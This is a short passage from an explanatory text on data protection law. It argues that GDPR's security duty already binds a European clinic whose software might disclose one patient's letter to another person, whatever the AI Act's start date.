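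The General Data Protection Regulation already requires a European clinic to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, whether or not its software uses AI. If the software returned Mr Hale's letter in answer to Ruth's question tomorrow, the clinic could not use the AI Act's later start date as a defence.
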